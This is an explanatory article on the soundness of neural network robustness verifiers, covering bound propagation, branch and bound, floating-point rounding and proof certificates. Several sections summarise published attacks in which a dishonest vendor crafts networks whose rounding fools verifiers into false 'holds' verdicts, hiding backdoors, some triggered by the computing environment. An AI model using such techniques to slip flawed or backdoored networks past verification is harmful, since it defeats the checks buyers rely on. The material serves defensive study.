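# Soundness of neural network verifiers and independently checkable robustness certificates

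## What a robustness verifier claims

In neural network verification, a field of computer science, researchers try to prove what a trained network will do on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tested. Most of this work concerns robustness. Suppose a defence ministry buys an image classifier for a reconnaissance drone. The vendor supplies the network as a file and states that, on 500 given test images, no change of up to 2/255 in the brightness of each pixel alters the network's answer. Neither the ministry nor the vendor can try all the altered images, because even a small picture has too many for any computer to run through. The vendor's statement rests on the output of a verifier, a program that analyses all the altered images at once, and the ministry has to decide how far to trust that program.

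The demand for such proofs goes back to adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they worked against the attacks then known, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken them. A failed attack is poor evidence of robustness because a better attack may succeed, so a verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists.

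### Robustness, margin and verdict

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Local robustness* at an input x₀, with radius ε, means that the network assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of x₀. Distance here usually means the largest change in any single coordinate, so the allowed set for an image is a box in which each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. The property applies only to one image and its surroundings, so a vendor who claims it for 500 images makes 500 separate claims, which do not cover robustness at any other image.

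Verifiers work with the *margin*, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as the margin staying above zero on the whole set of allowed inputs. Whether the network labels all of these inputs correctly then depends on the smallest margin in the set, and a verifier's main job is to find a lower bound on it.

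A network can be robust around an image it misclassifies. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image may provably give the same wrong answer for everything near it. Researchers therefore report *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it has been proved robust within the stated radius. This figure is a lower bound on the true share, since a proof attempt can fail on an image where the network is robust.

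A verifier receives two files. One holds the network, usually in a format called ONNX, and the other holds the property, in a language called VNN-LIB. By convention, the property file describes a *counterexample*, an input in the allowed set on which the property fails. The verdicts therefore confuse newcomers, because "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property is violated, while "UNSAT" means that none exists and the property holds. The third possible verdict is "unknown". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. It also says that neither format had a formally defined meaning. VNN-LIB 2.0, which came into use in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing, but a mistake in those thousands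 of lines would still produce a correct verdict on a property the user didn't intend to check.

A verifier is *sound* if every one of its "holds" verdicts is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every case within its scope. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "holds" whenever it finds none. That program approves every robust network, but also some that are not robust. The buyer needs soundness, while incompleteness is mostly a problem for the vendor because it leaves some robust networks without a proof.

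### Three things called a certificate

The vendor's paperwork probably includes the word "certificate", which people in this field use for things that deserve quite different amounts of trust.

"Certificate" may refer to the vendor's claim that the network is robust within some radius. Brau and colleagues come close to this use when they define a certificate as a radius within which the prediction cannot change. The word may also refer to the verifier's verdict, a single word or number given without supporting reasons. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), for instance, a network has a robustness certificate for an input when the verifier's lower bound on the margin is positive.

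A *proof certificate* is a file that records why the verdict is true. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended an existing verifier, Marabou, to produce such files, so that a simple external program, called a *checker*, could test them. This use of "certificate" is closer to the older one in optimisation, where the word means information for judging how good a solution is. A buyer who accepts a bare statement trusts the vendor, and one who accepts a verdict trusts the verifier's code and the machine it ran on. With a proof certificate, the buyer can instead run and trust the checker, which is a much smaller program than the verifier.

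### Bounds on a small network

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a verifier arrives at "holds". Both neurons are of the commonest kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The input x ranges over [−1, 1], that is, within radius 1 of x₀ = 0. The neurons compute

a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x − 1).

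The correct class has the score 0.6 + b, the only other class has the score a, and so the margin is

m = 0.6 − a + b.

With a single input, we can work out the margin by hand. For x below 0, both neurons give 0 and the margin is 0.6. Between 0 and 0.5, only a is active and the margin is 0.6 − x. Above 0.5, b grows twice as fast as a, so the margin rises again and equals x − 0.4. The minimum margin is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the network is robust on this range. Nobody can graph the margin this way for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier instead uses *bound propagation*, which computes limits, layer by layer, on the values each neuron can take.

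The version that takes the least computation tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Since x is in [−1, 1], a lies in [0, 1]. The other neuron's input, 2x − 1, lies in [−3, 1], so b also lies in [0, 1]. The lower limit on the margin uses the largest a, because a enters with a minus sign, and the smallest b, which gives 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. The margin never falls below −0.4, so the limit is true, but a negative limit proves nothing about robustness. It pairs a = 1, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. This happens because plain intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network this information is lost at every layer, and Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, note that the limits often become vacuous.

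A tighter method keeps the link to x by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. If the number z entering a ReLU is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, the ReLU is itself a straight line. Only *unstable* neurons, for which z may have either sign, need approximation. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of the ReLU fits inside a triangle. Two sides are the lower limits 0 and z, and the third is the line u(z − l)/(u − l) from (l, 0) to (u, u). This *triangle relaxation* is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex region that contains it.

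For a, the upper side of the triangle is (x + 1)/2. For b, the lower sides are 0 and 2x − 1. Therefore

m ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + max(0, 2x − 1),

and the right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.15. At that point the triangle permits a to be as high as 0.75, although the neuron really gives 0.5. The excess of 0.25 is exactly the gap between −0.15 and the true minimum of 0.1.

Fast verifiers simplify further and keep one lower line per unstable neuron, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. They then replace a and b by their lines and collect the terms in x before inserting any numbers, a step called back-substitution. For the small network this gives

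m ≥ 0.1 − α + (2α − 0.5)x.

Le and colleagues describe two ways of choosing α. DeepPoly takes 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. Here that is 0, which gives a limit of −0.4, the same as plain intervals. α-CROWN tunes α by gradient descent, and at α = 0.25 it would reach −0.15, the best limit the triangles allow. Every α between 0 and 1 yields a valid limit, so bad tuning makes the limit less precise but not unsound.

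But −0.15 is negative too. A verifier that stopped at this point would have to answer "unknown", having neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Splitting into cases

*Branch and bound* handles a hard case by splitting it into easier ones and bounding each separately. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several seemingly different published verifiers were special cases of this scheme.

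In the small network a single split is enough. Take the neuron b and treat its two phases separately.

- If 2x − 1 ≤ 0, then x lies in [−1, 0.5] and b is exactly 0. The range for a has shrunk, so the upper side of its triangle drops to (x + 1)/3. The margin is at least 0.6 − (x + 1)/3, which is never below 0.1.
- If 2x − 1 ≥ 0, then x lies in [0.5, 1] and both neurons are stable. The margin is exactly x − 0.4, again never below 0.1.

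Both limits are positive and the two cases together cover the whole range, so the verdict is "holds".

Plain intervals would also complete the proof, but with more work. Halving every range that still fails produces six pieces, most of them near x = 0.5. The first is [−1, 0], and the narrowest are only 0.0625 wide. Verifiers often have to choose between computing tighter bounds on each piece and using more pieces. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. For images, verifiers more often split on neurons, as above, because the number of input boxes becomes unmanageable as the number of pixels grows.

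Once every neuron has a fixed phase, the network is a linear function and no approximation error remains, so branch and bound can be complete. It can also be impractically slow, because n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Isac and colleagues recall that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with only ReLUs and properties made of simple linear constraints, so no one expects a method that is fast in every case.

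The verifier α,β-CROWN won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that begins with an attack, following gradients downhill from many starting points in search of a counterexample. If the verifier finds one, it stops. Otherwise it runs bound propagation once over the whole set. If the resulting bound is not positive, it starts splitting the set into pieces, with further attacks on the pieces as it goes. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown". A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time. A "holds" verdict may therefore rest on a huge number of small calculations that no person has checked, and if a bug made the verifier skip bounding one piece, the output would look the same.

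### What each verdict leaves to check

Changing the constant in the small network from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the property fail. A verifier should then return "violated" with x = 0.5 as the counterexample. Anyone can confirm this by hand, because at that input a is 0.5, b is 0, and the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the counterexample or whether its code has bugs.

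VNN-COMP's organisers run the network on each submitted counterexample themselves, in a fixed version of the standard program ONNX Runtime, and ignore the output the verifier reported. If two verifiers disagree, the one that answered "violated" must prove its answer. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the check is less clear-cut near the boundary, where rounding can push a margin to either side of zero. The 2026 rules give full points to a counterexample whose outputs miss the required values by no more than 10⁻⁴, but do not count such a near miss as evidence against another verifier's "holds".

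With the constant back at 0.6, the verdict is "holds", and no single run can confirm it. Evaluating the network at x = 0.5 gives 0.1, which agrees with the verdict. Every other trial agrees too, but none rules out a failure at another input. For one input stored in 32 bits, a buyer could test every value, since there are only about two billion such numbers between −1 and 1. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, used brute force of this kind to establish the right answers for single activation functions. The approach is infeasible for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs.

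A false "holds" can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Zhou and colleagues observe that the usual test problems have no known answers. If one verifier reports "holds" on a hard problem and no other tool finds a counterexample, nothing contradicts the report. A new verifier also has the most to gain on these hard problems. Some definitions of soundness, such as the one in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), cover both verdicts, requiring counterexamples to be genuine and proofs to be valid. A false counterexample can usually be caught by running the network on it, but an invalid proof is harder to catch, and Isac and colleagues remark that verifiers are as prone to error as any other program.

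Complexity theory suggests that better tools would not remove the imbalance. A counterexample is short and quick to check, and NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such evidence. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so if every "no" answer also had such evidence, NP would equal coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have it), contrary to a widely held conjecture. Evidence for "holds" exists, but it can be long. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number could be exponential in the number of neurons. For the small network, the evidence is only one split and a line of arithmetic for each half.

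### Rounding

Every calculation so far has used the *real-number model*, in which a network is a mathematical function and arithmetic is exact. The *deployed network*, which runs on the drone, uses *floating-point arithmetic*. The computer stores each number as a significand with a fixed number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two, and rounds whatever does not fit. The common 32-bit format stores 23 digits of the significand and the 64-bit format stores 52. Both also assume a leading 1 that is not stored, which brings the totals to 24 and 53. The 32-bit format can therefore represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, and the 64-bit format every whole number up to 2⁵³, but some larger whole numbers have to be rounded.

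Szász and colleagues illustrate the effect of precision with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which should equal 1. The intermediate value, 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217, is the first positive integer that 32-bit floating point cannot represent. It rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. In 64-bit floating point, 16,777,217 is represented exactly and the result is 1.

The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of the additions, and using more digits does not fix this. Under the usual rounding rule, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic evaluates (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 as 2⁵³, because the result is rounded back to 2⁵³ after each addition. It evaluates 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) as 2⁵³ + 2, because the two ones are added together first.

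Neural networks mostly compute long sums, and different hardware groups the terms differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary processor may add from one end to the other, whereas a graphics processor may divide the sum among thousands of parallel lanes and merge the partial results in its own pattern. Some chips also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round twice. Even one machine can give slightly different results from run to run if its lanes finish in a different order.

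Rounding can break even simple properties of a function. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. Manino and colleagues implemented it in 32-bit precision, the default in the main machine-learning libraries, and found that it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at an x about three millionths larger. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would be valid for the real-number model but not for the program.

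Rounding therefore occurs both when the verifier computes its limits and when the deployed network computes its scores, so the meaning of "sound" is unclear unless we specify which computation the verdict describes. The distinction hardly matters for the small network, because its smallest margin is 0.1, more than a million times larger than the 32-bit rounding errors involved. But if the constant 0.6 is replaced by 0.500000001, the smallest margin in exact arithmetic is one billionth, and a sound verifier may correctly answer "holds". The nearest 32-bit number to that constant is 0.5, so in 32-bit arithmetic the margin at x = 0.5 is exactly zero and the two classes tie.

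## Rounding errors inside the verifier

A verifier rounds its own calculations, so it can give a false "holds" even if the drone's network computes exactly and the real-number model describes it perfectly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) treats this rounding separately from rounding in the deployed network.

### Where the errors enter

The verifier's lower limit on the margin comes from long sums, and each rounding may push it up or down. A lower limit that the computer has rounded up may no longer be a lower limit. Suppose that an analysis finishes by computing

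16,777,218 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 3.5.

The exact result is −0.5, which proves nothing about robustness. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first sum, 16,777,219, falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,220. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 4, and subtracting 3.5 leaves +0.5, so the verifier reports "holds" without a valid proof.

Ordinary trained networks rarely contain such large terms, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But branch and bound stops splitting a piece as soon as its limit rises above zero, so some of the limits it accepts are barely positive. A run can have tens of thousands of pieces, and wrongly accepting one of them is enough to make the verdict false.

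Some verifiers pass part of the work to a solver for *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP), which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The verifier represents the phase of each unstable ReLU with a variable that is 0 or 1. The solver then finds either the smallest margin or any point where the margin is not positive. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi work in 64-bit floating point and accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi. This mostly produces false counterexamples, which the buyer can detect by running the network on them.

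The tolerance on optimality is more dangerous. Gurobi stops when changing any variable appears to lower the objective by no more than 10⁻⁶ per unit. Changing a variable by 1,000 units could still lower the objective by 0.001, in which case the reported minimum is too high. The verifier also cannot control the order in which the solver adds numbers. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that this order depends on many heuristics, which are typically secret in commercial products.

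Graphics processors add to the rounding error because programs often use them with the less precise 32-bit format. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team lists both formats for its verifier, along with a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks. A single verifier can therefore have all of these sources of error, depending on its settings.

### Attacks on MIPVerify and CROWN

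Zombori and colleagues assumed that the attacker designs the network, as a dishonest vendor could. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a MILP solver, with a network in which two very large terms cancel and leave a small number that decides the class. If the solver adds the terms in certain orders, rounding erases the small number. The solver then finds no input that changes the class, so MIPVerify returns "holds", although many such inputs exist in the real-number model of the network.

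They tried 8,500 parameter settings with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and MIPVerify gave the false verdict every time. Anyone who inspected these networks would notice the huge weights, so the researchers also built versions that spread them over 20 or 50 layers. At the weakest setting, 92% to 99% of the disguised networks still got a false verdict with all three solvers, and at stronger settings all of them did.

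They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier. Slightly brightening one corner pixel made the network shift its answer to the next digit. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or open to attack, the same figure as for the clean network, when the true figure was 100%.

Zombori and colleagues proposed defending against the attack by adding random noise to the weights, which disrupts the exact cancellation. Noise of one part in a billion left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. Such noise permanently disables the backdoor about half the time. When it didn't, MIPVerify found the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. A buyer could add the noise with little effort and deploy the noisy network instead of the original. But the defence is specific to this attack, and they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

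Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, first assumed a weaker attacker who can choose the inputs but not alter the network. They trained ordinary robust networks and adjusted the brightness of images until MIPVerify could only just verify them as robust. The smallest margin around such an image is close to zero, so rounding can decide the class. They then searched near each image for one that the network misclassified when run. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the network, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 66 were on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 16 were on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

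In those 82 cases, both the verifier and the running network had rounded, and a misclassified image does not show which one's rounding caused the discrepancy. Some of the verdicts may have been true of the real-number model, so 82 is not a count of errors in the verifier's arithmetic.

The same attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, because CROWN's bounds happened to be loose. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the adjusted ones, where its lower bounds were already below zero.

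That protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard let the attacker choose the weights too. CROWN merges layers whose neurons are always active, and the merged weights differ slightly from what the network computes layer by layer. They built a network whose decision depended on these differences, and found counterexamples to CROWN's verdict for all five ways of running the network. For a buyer, the vendor's control over the weights therefore matters more than whether the verifier is complete.

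### Tests of current verifiers

In the July 2026 workshop paper *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot looked for such errors in current verifiers. They gave each verifier five minutes per problem on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark of 100 problems designed to test whether verifiers answer correctly. They switched off the attacks that most verifiers run first, because an attack that finds a counterexample ends the run before any mistake in the bounding code can show.

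On two of the nine problems, NeuralSAT, Marabou and the researchers' own solver, JET, all reported counterexamples. α,β-CROWN answered "holds" for both on a CPU, but on a GPU it answered "holds" for one and "unknown" for the other. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, answered "holds" for both on a GPU. Of the nine problems, NeuralSAT decided eight and crashed on the other, while Marabou decided six, reporting a counterexample for each.

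α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on SAT-ReLU in the 2025 competition. Its team had configured it to combine attacks with a MILP solver, so that result did not test the default branch and bound on its own. A vendor who turns off the attacks to save time, or whose attacks fail, depends on the default branch and bound, which went wrong in July.

The tests cover only nine problems, and Tsao and Talbot did not trace the cause of the false verdicts. Rounding is a plausible cause, especially since α,β-CROWN gave different verdicts on the two processors, but a programming error could also explain them. PyRAT's sound mode, which rounds safely, ran out of time on both problems, so the tests do not show whether safe rounding would have corrected the verdicts.

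Their separate test of Gurobi is weaker evidence. They gave it a system of equations with sines and cosines and compared its solution with that of IBEX, a solver that returns small boxes guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values fell outside the matching box, by at most a few times 10⁻¹⁴. Gurobi's solution is therefore inexact, as its tolerances allow, but an error this small does not show that a verifier using Gurobi would wrongly report that a property holds for a network.

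### Rounding outward

The established remedy is to keep two numbers for each quantity, a lower limit that the program always rounds down and an upper limit that it always rounds up. Applied to the earlier sum in 32-bit arithmetic, the method gives:

1. Adding 1 to 16,777,218 gives 16,777,219, which the format cannot represent. The program rounds it down for one limit and up for the other, and stores [16,777,218, 16,777,220].
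2. Subtracting 16,777,216 gives [2, 4], with no rounding needed.
3. Subtracting 3.5 gives [−1.5, 0.5].

The exact result, −0.5, lies inside the final interval. The verifier has to use the lower limit, −1.5, so it correctly returns "unknown". To multiply two intervals, the program computes the four products of their endpoints, then rounds the smallest down and the largest up. A ReLU needs no rounding, because it only replaces negative endpoints with zero.

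The method works only if the verifier applies it everywhere. A verifier that encloses neurons between straight lines must also bound the rounding errors in the lines' coefficients. Zombori and colleagues note that the published version of ReluVal, a verifier designed around reliable intervals, computed these coefficients in ordinary floating point and so was not fully reliable. The same problem arises when a verifier that computes its bounds carefully passes hard cases to an ordinary MILP solver.

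Outward rounding loosens the bounds by an amount that depends on the order of the operations. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) show this for the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding the ones separately yields the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4], which contains the exact sum but is four units wide. Adding the ones together first yields exactly 2⁵³ + 2.

In a deep network the widening accumulates from layer to layer, and how much this matters depends mostly on the number format. Murray measured the effect on GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and rounds outward. The table gives certified robust accuracy, in per cent, for five networks. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits, used here in two versions.

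| Network | 64-bit analysis | 64-bit analysis with an allowance for a 32-bit network | 32-bit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Outward rounding caused no measurable loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it left almost no proofs on four of the five networks. GPUPoly's 32-bit analysis also allows for rounding in the deployed network. The middle column shows only roughly how much of the loss comes from that allowance, because Murray's middle setting leaves out the 32-bit rounding of additions. Murray attributes the near-total loss of proofs in the last column to GPUPoly's own outward rounding, which compounds through back-substitution. A vendor who needs sound verdicts should therefore run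 the analysis in 64-bit arithmetic, even if the network uses 32-bit.

How much sound rounding slows a verifier depends on the software. PyRAT's sound mode decided only one of Tsao and Talbot's nine problems, which they attribute to the overhead of repeatedly switching the processor's rounding mode. PyRAT's graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that does not let programs control the direction of rounding. GPUPoly instead uses custom code that calls the graphics processor's own instructions for rounding up or down. Serre, Müller and colleagues report in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification* that GPUPoly proved robustness for a network of a million neurons and 34 layers in about 34.5 milliseconds. JET also rounds outward on a graphics processor and made no errors in the July tests, but it decided only two of the nine problems. It uses plain intervals,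 which were too loose or too slow for the larger ones.

Few leading tools claim to round safely. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. Of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, only PyRAT's description claims floating-point soundness, and it limits the claim to soundness "on CPU".

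PyRAT's developers stated that limit in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), they claimed floating-point soundness without stating the limit, although the same description mentions fast computation on graphics processors. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall write in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) that users can turn the sound mode off for speed, and that this mode guarantees soundness for real arithmetic, which leaves out rounding in the deployed network. PyRAT took third place in 2026 on a machine with a graphics processor. A buyer who receives a PyRAT verdict should ask which mode produced it.

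### Demanding a larger margin

A simpler remedy is to leave the verifier's arithmetic unchanged and accept "holds" only if the lower limit exceeds a threshold such as 10⁻⁴ instead of zero. The vendor can do this with almost any verifier by writing the stricter requirement into the property file. Images whose limits fall between zero and the threshold can then no longer be certified. A similar idea is to verify a slightly larger radius than the one claimed. Jia and Rinard consider verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, but they reject the reasoning because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference.

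A fixed threshold also does not adjust for the scale of the scores. If a vendor multiplies all the final scores by 1,000, the network assigns the same classes, but every margin and its errors become 1,000 times larger. A limit of 10⁻⁶ that failed the threshold now passes, although it is no more reliable.

A false limit can also be far from zero. Zombori and colleagues designed their network as a switch with two widely separated positions, and rounding made the solver use the wrong one. On the backdoored classifier, MIPVerify in effect analysed the clean network, whose margins were large, so a modest threshold on the final margin would not have exposed the backdoor.

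The threshold is justified if someone has proved that the total rounding error cannot exceed it. For a sum of *n* products, numerical analysts have a standard result: barring overflow and underflow, the error is at most

*nu*/(1 − *nu*) × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

Here *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the absolute values of the products in a first-layer neuron add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.018 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in 64-bit arithmetic. Typical errors are much smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case. In 16-bit arithmetic, *nu* is 1.5 and the formula gives no bound.

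Because the formula uses absolute values, it also guards against cancellation. Two very large terms of opposite sign can add up to almost nothing, but the sum of their absolute values is very large, and the allowance grows with it. For the network of Zombori and colleagues, the allowance would exceed the small number that decides the class, so the verifier would have to return "unknown".

Murray used this approach for a different kind of certificate, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. The calculation needs an upper limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. Murray computed this limit in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven bound on the rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network this took 19.5 seconds, whereas an earlier program that used exact fractions needed tens of hours. The two results agreed to within four parts in 10¹¹ for each layer.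 Exact fractions, which checkers of proof certificates also use, need no allowance for rounding error but are too slow for much of a verifier's work.

A justified threshold therefore depends on the network, the set of inputs and the sequence of operations, and it must allow for later layers multiplying early errors. The vendor can derive such a threshold for bound propagation because the operations are known, but outsiders cannot derive one for a commercial MILP solver whose heuristics are secret. Jia and Rinard suggest using a conservative solver that rounds in the safe direction, though nobody had applied one to neural networks at the time of their paper.

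A threshold chosen by habit still has some value if the buyer trained the network or trusts whoever did. The rounding errors in such a network are usually far smaller than 10⁻⁴, and the threshold removes the borderline cases that Jia and Rinard's first attack relied on. But if an untrusted vendor supplied the weights, the buyer should ask for the calculation behind the threshold, and treat the threshold as a guess if there is none.

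## Differences between the verified network and the running network

The ministry can be misled by relying on a proof even if the verifier makes no rounding errors. The proof may be correct for the real-number model while the drone computes a slightly different function that misclassifies an image inside the certified set.

The vendor's ONNX file does not fully determine which function the drone computes. It lists the layers and their weights, but Manino and colleagues note that the format does not prescribe an order for the arithmetic, so one file can give different results on different platforms. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof language Lean, notes that a trained network may exist as a PyTorch program, an exported graph and a compiler's internal code. The meaning of the exported version depends on assumptions about tools and versions, which can differ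 between runtimes.

Someone who knows the number format and the order of operations can still be wrong about the function the running network computes. Murray compared individual operations in the machine-learning library TensorFlow with the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic. In the 32-bit and 64-bit formats, TensorFlow replaced extremely small results with zero, and it has no supported setting to prevent this.

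### Three meanings of "sound"

Let m(x) be the margin in exact arithmetic and m̂(x) the margin that a particular program computes. A full definition of m̂(x) has to state the number format, the order of additions in every sum, the rounding rule, and the code for functions such as tanh. A "holds" verdict may then stand for any of these claims about the allowed set:

- For the real-number model, m(x) > 0 at every input.
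- For one fixed program, m̂(x) > 0 at every input that its number format can represent.
- For every order of operations, m̂(x) > 0 at all those inputs, whichever order the hardware chooses for each sum.

A verifier can be sound for the real-number model, for one program, or for every order of operations. In each case, soundness means that the corresponding claim is true whenever the verifier returns "holds".

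*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines a *reduction order* as a list of rules, one for each length of sum. A layer with *n* inputs multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products according to the rule for length *n*, and then adds a constant called the bias. All sums of the same length therefore follow the same rule, but a graphics processor may use different orders in different layers or on different runs. A guarantee for such hardware has to let each sum have its own order.

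A proof that holds for every order also holds for any single program with the same format and rounding rule. This is the only safe inference among the three claims. To see why, suppose each sum in this table is the margin of some network at one input.

| Margin | Exact value | Added from left to right | Added in another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ − 1, in 64-bit arithmetic | 1 | −1 | 1, if the first two ones are added together first |
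| 16,777,218 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 3.5, in 32-bit arithmetic | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5, if the two large numbers are combined first |

In the first row, the exact margin and the margin computed by the program that adds the ones together first are both positive, but the left-to-right program computes a negative margin and picks the wrong class. In the second row, the exact margin is negative, but the left-to-right program computes a positive one. Changing the order of addition makes the computed margin negative too.

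Even a proof that covers every order of addition guarantees nothing about the real-number model. If the second sum is spread over three layers of one neuron each, with an input of 16,777,218 and one addition per layer, the hardware has no order to choose. Every 32-bit program that follows the standard rounding rule then outputs 0.5, but the exact output is still −0.5. This mismatch doesn't harm the ministry, because the drone never runs the real-number model, but it can make a valid counterexample fail. When Manino and colleagues translated networks from the annual competition into C, the known counterexamples to 2 of 208 properties stopped working.

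### Backdoors that respond to the environment

Szász and colleagues distinguish *theoretical soundness* from *practical soundness*. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the network's exact output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. A practically sound verifier gives correct bounds on what the network outputs when it runs, in an environment that may vary randomly. They claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of is practically sound.

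Even a verifier that rounds outward can miss the running network's output if it adds numbers in a different order. If it tracks intervals in the network's number format and adds in the network's order, its intervals contain the network's results, because at each step the network's rounded value lies between the value rounded down and the value rounded up. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) uses the example of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1. A network that adds the ones one at a time outputs 2⁵³. A verifier that adds the ones together first gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2, which is tighter than the interval it would get using the network's order but excludes the network's output.

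A difference in number format has the same effect. A 64-bit analysis computes narrow bounds around the exact value, but a 32-bit network rounds much more coarsely, so its output can fall outside them. A vendor who uses 64-bit analysis to keep the verifier's own errors small therefore still needs to allow for the 32-bit network's rounding errors.

Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on networks with a backdoor triggered by the computing environment instead of the input. Part of the network computes a number that depends on how the machine rounds, and that number determines whether the rest behaves normally or maliciously. The number may differ between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, or between a CPU and a GPU that add in different orders. Such a network passes verification and then misbehaves on a machine that rounds differently. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers that they tried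 were vulnerable.

Unlike the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues, this kind can work even when the verifier is right about the network's exact output. Ordinary tests may also miss the backdoor if the ministry runs them on a workstation. If the ministry measures accuracy on the drone's own hardware, it will detect a backdoor that spoils every answer there, but may miss a subtler one. A later software update could also change the network's behaviour by changing the order of additions, even if the weights stay the same.

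Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is also computationally much harder to achieve. One difficulty is the number of orders in which a sum can be computed. Three numbers can be added in three ways, and ten numbers in 34,459,425. A verifier cannot try every order for a sum with hundreds of terms, so it needs a bound that holds for all of them.

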